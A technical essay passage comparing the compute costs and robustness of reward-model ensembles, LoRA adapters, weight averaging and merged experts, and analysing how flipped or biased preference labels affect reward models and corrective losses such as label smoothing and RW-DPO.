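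Best-of-n is the least favorable case for ensembles because it involves no training, so scoring makes up a larger share of the computation. Generating and scoring a response takes 4N operations with one reward model and 12N with five, which is three times as many. A developer who uses best-of-n to answer users needs this extra computation for every request.

Running times differ from these counts because a language model writes one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory at each step, which leaves most of the processor's arithmetic capacity idle. A reward model processes the finished response in a single pass and uses that capacity much better. Writing therefore takes a larger share of the total time than its count of 2N would indicate, and extra reward models usually add less than 40% or 67%. Running them on separate processors reduces the added time further but requires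 more hardware. The counts also leave out the prompt and the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text.

The time needed for scoring alone grows in proportion to the number of models. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed reward models based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. One model took 382 milliseconds to score 32 texts of 520 tokens, and an ensemble of four took 1,544, or 4.04 times as long. At that speed, scoring a million responses, about as many as in a main training run of the 2020 summarization work, takes 3.3 hours with one model and 13.4 with four. Training took about one hour for the single model and four for the ensemble, so scoring a million responses with the ensemble takes more than three times as long as training it.

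### What a regularizer costs

Some regularizers add almost no computation. Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty needs only the average of scores that training already computes. GRM, from Yang and colleagues, adds more computation because it also runs the language head during training. The head has one row of weights for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so its size varies a lot between models. Mistral 7B has 32,000 entries and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its head has 131 million weights, about 2% of the network. Gemma 2B has 256,000 entries and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so its head has 524 million weights, about a quarter as many as the rest of the network.

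GRM's default language-head loss covers only the preferred response, which roughly halves the extra computation, to about 1% for Mistral and 13% for Gemma. The output of Gemma's language head for one 1,024-token text takes about 1 GB of memory in 32-bit form. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether their 93.6 GPU-hours include the language-head loss, but it should make little difference for a Mistral model.

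The DPO variant needs a frozen copy of the base model, which takes another 14 GB at 7 billion parameters and has to process both responses in every pair. Developers can reduce this overhead by running the copy over the data once before training and storing the probability of each response.

Tuning the regularizer can take more compute than the regularizer itself. Trying five values of α, the weight of the language-head loss, takes five training runs, or about 468 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, as much as training five ensemble members. The developer then keeps only one model, so scoring takes the compute and memory of a single model. Fewer trials may be enough, since Yang and colleagues used the same default α for both model sizes. Ensembles need tuning too. A developer can change the weight of a variance penalty without training new reward models, but has to train another policy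 to see the effect under PPO.

### Several scoring heads on one network

An ensemble needs fewer computing resources when its members share part of the network. In the table below, M is the number of parameters in the language model without its scoring head, L is the number in a scoring head, and A is the number in a LoRA add-on, called an adapter. The memory figures are for five members based on a 7-billion-parameter model.

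| Design | Parameters for k members | Weights in memory | Passes through the network per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | 70 GB | 5 |
| One LoRA adapter and head per member | M + kL + kA | About 14.2 GB | 5 |
| Several heads on one network | M + kL | 14 GB | 1 |
| Members merged into one model | M + L | 14 GB | 1 |

Putting several heads on one network takes almost no extra memory or computation. A linear head for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 4,000 weights, and the network only has to compute the hidden state once. But the ensemble members then differ very little, because they all use the same hidden state. If h is that hidden state and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two heads, their scores differ by (w₁ − w₂) · h. If the network gives two responses almost the same hidden state even though one contains a serious mistake, every head will give them almost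 the same score.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with three separate models and with three LoRA members, averaging the scores in each case. The policy and the reward models all started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers against those of an older GPT-3 model, and all three ensembles had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 responses, separate models and LoRA members did best. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean performed about as well as using the mean alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, a similar 2024 design by Ahmed and colleagues, which also used separate heads on a shared network, matched a full ensemble.

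Freezing the network further reduces the computation and memory needed for training. The ten-head ensemble in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trains only the heads, which have 2,048 weights each, or 20,480 in total. Since the hidden states never change, a developer can compute them once and store them. For 40,000 pairs, they take about 330 MB in 16-bit form, and training ten heads on them requires very little computation.

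Such heads should disagree little about preferences. With the hidden states fixed, training a linear head is ordinary logistic regression, so different random seeds do not lead to separate local optima. Heads trained on the same pairs move toward the same weights wherever the data determine them, and keep their random starting values only in directions where the two responses of a pair never differ. Their disagreement can therefore flag a response with unusual features, but not a feature that the frozen network gets wrong.

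Those leftover random weights can still make the scores look very uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured disagreement among ten identically trained reward models on the four parts of RewardBench, first in the score of the better response and then in the gap between the two responses:

| Part of RewardBench | Average variance of the score | Average variance of the gap |
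|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If each model's errors on the two responses were independent, the gap between their scores would have about twice the variance of a single score. It had much less, and almost none on reasoning, so the models disagreed there mostly about the zero point for each prompt, not about which response was better. Before relying on the variance of an ensemble designed to save computation or memory, developers should check whether its members also disagree about these gaps.

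A frozen network also limits accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network. With the network frozen, the reward model chose the preferred response in 63.8% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% when the network was fully adaptable. The frozen version had already reached 63.9% with 40,000 pairs, so ten times as much data didn't help. The gap should be smaller if the frozen network has already learned from preference data.

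### LoRA ensembles

LoRA lets each member change the hidden states a little. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, a member uses

W + BA

where W stays frozen, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the two small matrices have 262,144 weights together, compared with 16.8 million in W, or about 1.6%. B starts at zero, so at first every member has exactly the same hidden states as the original network.

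Five LoRA adapters take little memory. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a five-member ensemble on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The trained parameters total only 1.25% of the model's, or less than 0.2 GB at 16 bits each. Training also needs much less memory, because the optimizer stores data only for the adapters. But LoRA doesn't reduce the computation needed for scoring. The adapters change the hidden states throughout the network, so each response must pass through it once per member, and the 40% and 67% increases remain.

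When Zhang and colleagues trained only adapters and heads, their reward models performed poorly because the underlying network had never learned to predict preferences. They therefore first trained the whole network, with several heads, on one set of preference pairs. They then gave each ensemble member its own adapter and trained it on a second set, which contained human preferences. Every member inherits whatever mistakes the network learned in the first stage.

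Even so, the LoRA ensemble did well. Policies trained with PPO received these scores on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions:

| Ensemble of three | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.70 | 3.63 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Several heads | 4.73 | 3.67 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA members | 4.86 | 3.84 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The differences are roughly as large as the uncertainties, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The LoRA members also learned from the human preferences last, which may have helped them. Still, the results suggest that three adapters can replace three full models without an obvious loss.

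The evidence on uncertainty is less favorable to plain LoRA. Zhai and colleagues found that disagreement between ordinary LoRA members rose quickly at the start of policy training and was then little help in distinguishing good summaries from those of an overoptimized policy. They suspected that the members were too similar because each learns only a small change to the same network.

Their remedy is to reward differences between the adapters during training. They stack the A matrices of all members into one tall matrix and increase the ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm. A matrix's singular values describe how strongly it acts in each of several perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm is the sum of these values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

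Suppose two members each have an A with a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are both 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Rewarding a higher ratio therefore pushes members to use different directions of the hidden state, but it does not guarantee that their scoring errors differ, because two directions can carry the same misleading information.

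The LoRA ensembles were somewhat more accurate than a single fully trained reward model. With Llama 2, the single model chose the preferred response 68.5% of the time, the plain ensemble 71.0% and the diversified one 72.0%. With a much smaller OPT model, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, barely changed. With Llama 2, the average mismatch fell from 0.515 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, still very large.

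The benefit was clearer when Zhai and colleagues trained policies. For summarization, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with 350-million-parameter reward models and checked it with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Optimizing the mean of the diversified ensemble still led to overoptimization, but subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation eliminated it in tests with four random seeds. The full method also beat ordinary RLHF with a single reward model, though the KL penalty differed as well as the reward. It beat ordinary RLHF on question answering too, but the gold model there had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter reward models it was supposed to check. Calculating the singular values slows training, but Zhai and colleagues don't report by how much.

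### Averaging the members' weights

A developer can also train several reward models and then merge them into one, so that scoring costs no more than with a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, do this by averaging the models' weights. If φ₁, …, φ_k are the complete sets of weights from k training runs, the final reward model uses

φ̄ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k) / k

For most pairs of neural networks, averaging the weights would produce a network that performs very badly. Suppose one unit in a network responds to politeness and another to length. Swapping the two units along with all their connections produces a network that gives exactly the same scores. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks produces two identical units that each respond to the same mixture of politeness and length, so the averaged network can no longer separate the two qualities.

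Averaging works when the networks start from the same pretrained model and don't move far from it, because each unit then keeps its role. For small differences between the members, the score changes almost linearly with the weights:

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φ_i − φ̄)

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄. Averaging both sides over the members makes the last term vanish, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. The merged model's score is therefore close to the average of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on summaries from language models that had not contributed to the training data. The merged model was at least as accurate as the average of its two members, and about as accurate as an ensemble that averaged their scores.

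To keep the members compatible, the team first trains a scoring head with the network frozen and then gives every member that head. The members see the data in different orders and use different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off part of the network during training). Some also start from different points of the same supervised fine-tuning run. Developers try such settings anyway when tuning a model, so the tuning runs can also serve as ensemble members. In principle, that could include the five runs with different values of α.

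Weight averaging can't be used with the most diverse ensembles, because their members are pretrained separately. Separate pretraining helped in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. A merged model also returns only one score, so a developer can't measure disagreement among members, take their minimum score or subtract a variance penalty.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, based on the small Google language model PaLM-XXS, to judge summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from the larger PaLM-L. They ranked the ten by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from other models and merged the best two, the best six or all ten. A policy trained for 3,500 steps against the six-model merge beat one trained for 3,000 steps against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L also judged these comparisons, so the evaluation treated any bias the reward models had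 learned from its labels as correct.

A separate, larger reward model scored the same policies, with similar results. Every policy's score eventually fell, but as the number of merged models grew from two to six, the scores peaked higher and began to fall later. Merging all ten delayed the decline further without raising the peak, possibly because the last four models were less accurate. The merged model also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single model needed, as Coste and colleagues had found for ensembles.

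Ramé and colleagues compared merged reward models with ordinary ensembles more narrowly than their conclusions suggest. They averaged the scores of only two models, because using more would have taken too much computation. Merging two models beat averaging the scores of the same two, both in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. Part of the six-model merger's advantage over that two-member ensemble comes from having more members. An ordinary ensemble of six might do just as well as the six-model merger, but scoring would take six times as much computation.

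### Why merging weights can reduce memorization

Ramé and colleagues also reversed 25% of the training labels and compared merging a pair of models with ensembling them. The merged model agreed with the reversed labels less often than the ensemble did, by up to about 6 percentage points, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labeled training pairs, about equal or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries from new models. This last advantage was at most about 2 percentage points, though they describe it as large.

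They explain the pattern with a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a certain feature with probability p. In runs that learn it, the first layer detects the feature and the second layer uses it. In the other runs, neither happens. Averaging the scores of many runs keeps a fraction p of the feature's effect. Averaging the weights scales both the detection and the use by p, which leaves p² of the effect.

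A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full effect under both methods. If only one run in five learns a feature, such as an accidental detail that lets the network fit a wrong label, averaging scores leaves 20% of its effect and averaging weights leaves 4%. The 4% figure would be smaller in a network with more layers. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

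With the reversed labels, the merged models also beat the single models and the two-member ensemble in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning, as scored by the larger reward model. Ramé and colleagues go too far in concluding that averaging scores fails to make reward models more robust to wrong labels. In their own theory, averaging scores reduces the effect of a rarely learned feature, though less than merging does, and Coste and colleagues found a clear benefit from ensembles of five with the same share of labels reversed.

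Neither method removes a feature that all the runs learn, such as a preference for longer summaries, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training experts and merging them

WARM still requires a full training run for every member. *UMM-RM* trains one larger network in a single run instead. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes the hidden state at each token separately. Fu and Xue make eight copies of this network, called experts, which diverge as they train on preference data. One shared expert processes every token and has a weight of 0.75 in the layer's output. For each token, a small routing network picks two, four or six of the other seven experts, which share the remaining 0.25.

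After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one feed-forward network per layer:

merged weights = 0.75 · shared expert + g₁ · expert 1 + … + g₇ · expert 7

The seven coefficients g add up to 0.25. They start equal, and an extra training phase adjusts them using 1,000 pairs from the training set. This phase has at most 200 steps and a learning rate of 0.0001. With Adam, the optimizer used in the rest of training, that can change each coefficient by only about 4%. The result should therefore be very close to a plain average of the seven experts, and the adjustment probably contributes little to the method's performance.

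These are the measured costs with TinyLlama. The last column adds the training time to the time needed to score a million responses:

| Reward model | Training | Scoring 32 responses | Training plus a million scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1 hour | 382 ms | 4.3 hours |
| Ensemble of four | About 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 17.4 hours |
| Experts, not merged | About 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 9.4 hours |
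| Experts, merged | About 2 hours | 382 ms | 5.3 hours |

By the same calculation, training four separate models and averaging their weights would take about 7.3 hours. The experts do need more memory during training. Feed-forward networks hold about 70% of TinyLlama's 1.1 billion parameters, so eight copies in every layer would raise the total to about 6.4 billion.

Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and human preferences, and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Against an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged experts it also fell after its peak but stayed much higher. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the final policies. These are the results for the version that used six routed experts per token:

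| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble of four, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble of four, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model did at least as well as an ensemble that takes four times as long to score a response. Its advantage over the mean is small, and the version with four routed experts lost to the mean more often than it won (17.1% to 11.8%). The six-expert and four-expert versions both generally had higher gold scores than a three-model version of WARM.

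The ordinary reward models in this study were weak, which makes them easy to beat. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the ordinary Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters chose the more helpful response only 44.6% of the time, and an ordinary Qwen model with 500 million parameters chose the more harmless one only 38.6% of the time. With six routed experts, these figures rose to 54.8% and 50.8%, so the Qwen model was still barely better than guessing. There was also little to gain in the policy comparison, where even the best version beat the policy it started from by only 7 percentage points.

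Merging may also weaken protection against overoptimization. With six routed experts, the gold score peaked higher under the merged model but then declined, while under the unmerged model it generally kept rising. Lowering the shared expert's weight from 0.75 to 0.5 gave the highest final gold score of the four settings, and 0.9 gave the lowest. At 0.1, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score kept rising. A developer would probably have to tune this weight, and each value requires another two-hour training run, plus a PPO run to check whether the gold score declines.

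## What wrong labels do to each approach

Ensembles and single regularized models learn from the same imperfect labels. The amount of damage depends on whether the mistakes are random or favor a certain kind of response.

### Random flips shrink score gaps but keep the order

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a random error then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A label in favor of A comes either from a preference for A that survives or from a preference for B that the error reverses:

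observed probability = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If one response is truly preferred with probability p = 0.9 and a fraction e = 0.25 of labels are flipped at random, that response is labeled as preferred with probability 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that predicts a probability q is log[q/(1 − q)], so the ideal gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85.

The order survives, because subtracting ½ from both sides gives

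observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 50%, the response that most annotators prefer also wins most of the labels. These are the ideal gaps for three pairs:

| True probability p | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.07 | 0.40 |

Wrong labels shrink large gaps the most. However clear the preference is, the observed probability cannot exceed 1 − e, so at a flip rate of 25% no ideal gap exceeds log 3, or 1.10. The reduced gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, the ideal gaps at this flip rate are 0.85 for each of those pairs but only 1.07 between A and C, which is less than their sum. No three scores can match all three gaps, so training can only approximate them.

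Smaller gaps between scores do little harm by themselves. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. In PPO, halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty coefficient, so a developer can compensate by lowering it.

The larger effect is on the amount of data needed. At a flip rate of e, finding out which response most annotators prefer in a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. Artificial flips also add to the mistakes already in human labels. If annotators err at random on 25% of pairs and an experimenter then flips a random 25% of the labels, the two (1 − 2e) factors multiply to 0.25, so the total flip rate is 37.5%.

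These calculations assume that the reward model learns the observed probabilities. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can fit each label separately. Suppose a model has correctly learned a reward gap of 3 between two responses. A correct label pushes the gap wider with a strength of σ(−3), about 0.05, while a flipped label pushes it narrower with a strength of σ(3), about 0.95. Over repeated passes, the network can learn accidental details that identify the flipped pairs. It then ranks those pairs in the wrong order and may also misrank new responses that share those details.

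### What random noise did in experiments

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. The models made a single pass over the data, which leaves little opportunity for memorization. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered an 86-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, flipping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

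The average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were flipped. According to a fitted curve, it halved at a flip rate of 16% for the small model and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the ideal calculation, every gap has halved by a 25% flip rate, so the Gemma model's gaps probably depended on something besides the labels, such as the short training.

Wu describes the small loss of accuracy as a blind spot in standard evaluation. The algebra also implies a small loss, since accuracy measures only the order of the responses in each pair. But accuracy did hide some changes. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model made a different choice on 11% of the test pairs than it did when trained on clean labels, and the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

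The models also relied more on length as the noise increased. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With 50% flipped, the rank correlation was 0.39. The model could not have learned to prefer length from labels that were half flipped, so the preference must have come from the network or the training procedure. Ensemble members with the same pretraining could well share it.

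Ratings with several levels can be wrong in more ways than a simple choice. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on ratings from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their loss learns a set of thresholds that divide the score gap into seven intervals, one for each rating. They then corrupted the ratings in two ways and measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

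| Share of ratings changed | Moved up or down one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference, so the model's tolerance of this noise isn't surprising. A random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11% of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at this level matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, where the average moved from 65.4% to 65.5%, but on RewardBench it fell by 3.9 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since accuracy in the other column rose by 3.8 points between 75% and 100% noise. They didn't run a Bradley-Terry model under the same noise, so the experiment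 doesn't show that ordinal ratings make training more robust.

In the scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but it followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. With enough data, training on such labels recovers the true reward gaps, whereas uniform flips shrink them.

With noisy labels, the best attainable gold score still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model under best-of-n, this formula explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 99.2% without noise. Aouad and colleagues suspect that results with noisy labels follow the formula closely only in larger datasets. In their theoretical model, the noise averages out because each response appears in many comparisons. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, so noise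 could average out only through what the network learned across responses.

If the same growth law held for uniform flips, the effective loss of data would matter less than its size suggests. For close pairs, a 25% flip rate makes 300,000 labels worth roughly 75,000 clean ones, but this lowers the square root of the natural logarithm of the label count only from 3.55 to 3.35.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

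Wrong labels that consistently favor one feature can reverse the order of two answers with far fewer mistakes than random flips. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, but a quarter of those 60% choose the long answer anyway because it looks more thorough. Only 15% of the labels are then wrong, but the short answer gets just 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of them. With random flips at the same rate, it would still get 57%.

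If the long answer is the better one, the same habit exaggerates its lead. A true preference of 60% becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, and the ideal gap roughly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.85. A reward model trained on these labels learns to overrate length, and collecting more of them reduces the random error in its estimates but not this bias.

Real labeling mistakes are probably most common on pairs of responses that are close in quality. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses, and on some trials then showed them the response they had rejected as if it were their choice. In 91% of 200 such trials, they didn't object, and many justified the swapped choice, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. This suggests that many preferences are weak, but not that 91% of labels are wrong, because ordinary annotators don't have their choices swapped.

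In a further test, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by score gap instead of at random. Reversing the pairs with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps removed nearly all of it. After the narrow-gap reversals, the small model's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% seen when labels were flipped at random at a 50% rate.

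Bradley-Terry noise also falls mainly on close pairs, but its effect is mild. It makes the label of a close pair nearly random, which removes information, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group, which teaches the model to get the fine distinctions in those pairs backwards. Annotators' real mistakes probably lie somewhere in between.

### What an ensemble can average away

When all members of an ensemble are trained on the same labels, averaging cannot remove the error that those labels cause in every member. A different random set of flipped labels would have caused a different error, but no member is trained on such a set. Different seeds change only how each network fits the labels.

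Training each member on a random subset only partly varies the labels between members. If each member trains on a random half of the pairs, a flipped pair in one member's half has a 50% chance of also being in another's. The chance is about 63% with bagging and zero with separate slices.

Less overlap between the members' training data doesn't necessarily make their average more accurate. If label noise gives a simple estimate from n pairs a variance of V/n, then k members trained on separate slices of n/k pairs each have a variance of kV/n. Their average has a variance of V/n, the same as one model trained on all n pairs. Neural networks are more complicated than this, and subsets may still help when memorization is the problem, because a network can't memorize a flipped pair it has never seen.

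Training members on different subsets has a clearer benefit, which is that their disagreement becomes more informative. When all members see the same labels, an error those labels cause in every member doesn't appear in the variance. With different subsets, some of that error does appear, and a variance penalty or taking the minimum can reduce its effect. A bias throughout the dataset is in every subset, so it still doesn't appear in the disagreement.

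Coste and colleagues trained all five ensemble members on the same flipped labels. The gains reported with 25% of labels flipped therefore measure protection against unstable fitting, as do those from Ramé and colleagues' merged models. They don't show that an ensemble recovers the preferences behind the labels, and they provide little evidence about performance under noise that favors longer or more confident answers.

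### Correcting the loss of a single model

A developer who knows that some labels are wrong can also change the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as only partly certain:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(g) − α log σ(−g)

Here g is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and α is the assumed probability that the label is wrong. (The appendix of Yang and colleagues prints the same score difference in both terms; the second must be reversed, as it is here.) Because −log σ(−g) equals −log σ(g) + g, the formula simplifies to

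loss = −log σ(g) + αg

Smoothing penalizes the reward gap g. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at g = log[(1 − α)/α], or 2.20 for α = 0.1, so the gap no longer grows without limit. As a result, the model learns less extreme gaps for the labels it memorizes.

On average, label smoothing with α changes the target probability exactly as flipping another fraction α of the labels would, so it does not undo the effect of flips. In the earlier example, flips had already reduced the target probability from 0.90 to 0.70. Smoothing with α = 0.25 reduces it again, to 0.60, and the ideal gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41.

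The unbiased loss works in the opposite direction:

loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(g) + e log σ(−g)] / (1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. To check this, average the formula with weight 1 − e and the same formula with g reversed with weight e. The terms in log σ(−g) cancel, and those in log σ(g) add up to (1 − e)² − e², which is 1 − 2e. The formula also simplifies:

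loss = −log σ(g) − g · e/(1 − 2e)

Smoothing adds a penalty for the gap to the ordinary loss, while the unbiased loss subtracts a multiple of the gap. At e = 0.25, it subtracts half the gap.

The unbiased loss makes the gradient more variable. Reversing a label changes the gradient with respect to the reward gap g by 1 under the ordinary loss and by 1/(1 − 2e) under the unbiased loss. The variance that random flips add is therefore 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large, or four times when the flip rate e is 25%. The unbiased loss also has no lower limit for an individual pair, so a network that can memorize will keep widening the gap in the direction of the recorded label, even if that label is wrong.

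The developer also has to know the flip rate, e. If 10% of the labels are flipped and the true preference probability is 0.9, the observed probability is 0.82. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 25%, the implied true probability is (0.82 − 0.25)/0.5, or 1.14. No score gap can produce a probability above 1, so training pushes the gap toward infinity.

A third option puts the flip rate inside the logarithm: −log[(1 − e)σ(g) + eσ(−g)]. This noise-aware likelihood, which the statistician John Copas used in 1988, never exceeds log(1/e). At a flip rate of 25%, that limit is 1.39, and a label that contradicts a gap of 3 produces a gradient of size 0.08 on the gap, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss. Labels that contradict a confident prediction can therefore have little effect on training, even when the label is right and the prediction is wrong.

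### What correction costs when the labels are clean

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these losses with a method that judges each pair separately. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability weight w:

probability of the recorded label = w · σ(g) + (1 − w) · σ(−g)

A weight of w = 1 leaves a pair's label as given, w = ½ removes the pair's influence on training, and w = 0 reverses the label. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough.

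In simulations, the researchers knew the true preferences and which labels had been flipped. They designed the method for DPO, but the simulated model is logistic regression on fixed features, which is also what training a linear scoring head on a frozen network amounts to. The table gives the error in the estimated weights relative to the size of the true ones, under random flips:

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
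|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 |
| Unbiased | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 |

On clean labels, the unbiased loss nearly tripled the error because it corrected for flips that weren't there, while RW-DPO raised it by only 10%. Label smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss at every flip rate, as expected, since it shrinks the gaps a second time.

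The improvements were almost entirely in the scale of the estimated weights. The angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, averaged 0.383 radians with the ordinary loss and between 0.374 and 0.391 with the others. These corrections would have made little difference to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

The angle did get worse when Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference and gave the features a skewed distribution. It was 0.153 radians for a model trained on the correct labels. At a flip rate of 30%, it was 0.645 with the ordinary loss, 0.647 with the unbiased loss, 0.627 with the noise-aware likelihood and 0.625 with RW-DPO. RW-DPO, which weights each pair, therefore helped only slightly, and hardly more than the noise-aware likelihood, which uses a single flip rate for all pairs.

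They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 19,852 preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model compared its answers with those of policies trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. These are the win rates, where 50% means equally good:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
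| Unbiased loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing again did worse than no correction, even though it used the true flip rate. The unbiased loss also used the true rate, and it recovered about a third of the drop in performance at a 30% flip rate. RW-DPO remained robust at every flip rate. It also beat ordinary DPO on clean labels, although its accuracy on clean preference pairs fell slightly.

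It's less clear that RW-DPO succeeded by finding the wrong labels. It lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, blends each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also improved on ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so they probably work partly as general regularizers.

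### Finding the wrong labels

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can identify a flipped label. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true preference probabilities would misjudge a single label with probability 1/(1 + e^|g|), where g is the true gap. This probability is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 40% for a gap of 0.41.

With a flip rate of 25%, a similar calculation shows which labels are worth reversing. Suppose the true preference for A is 0.9 but the label favors B. A flip produces such a label with probability 0.25 × 0.9, and an ordinary minority opinion produces one with probability 0.75 × 0.1, so the chance that the label is a flip is 75%. If the true preference is only 0.6, the chance drops to 33%, and reversing the label would usually be a mistake.

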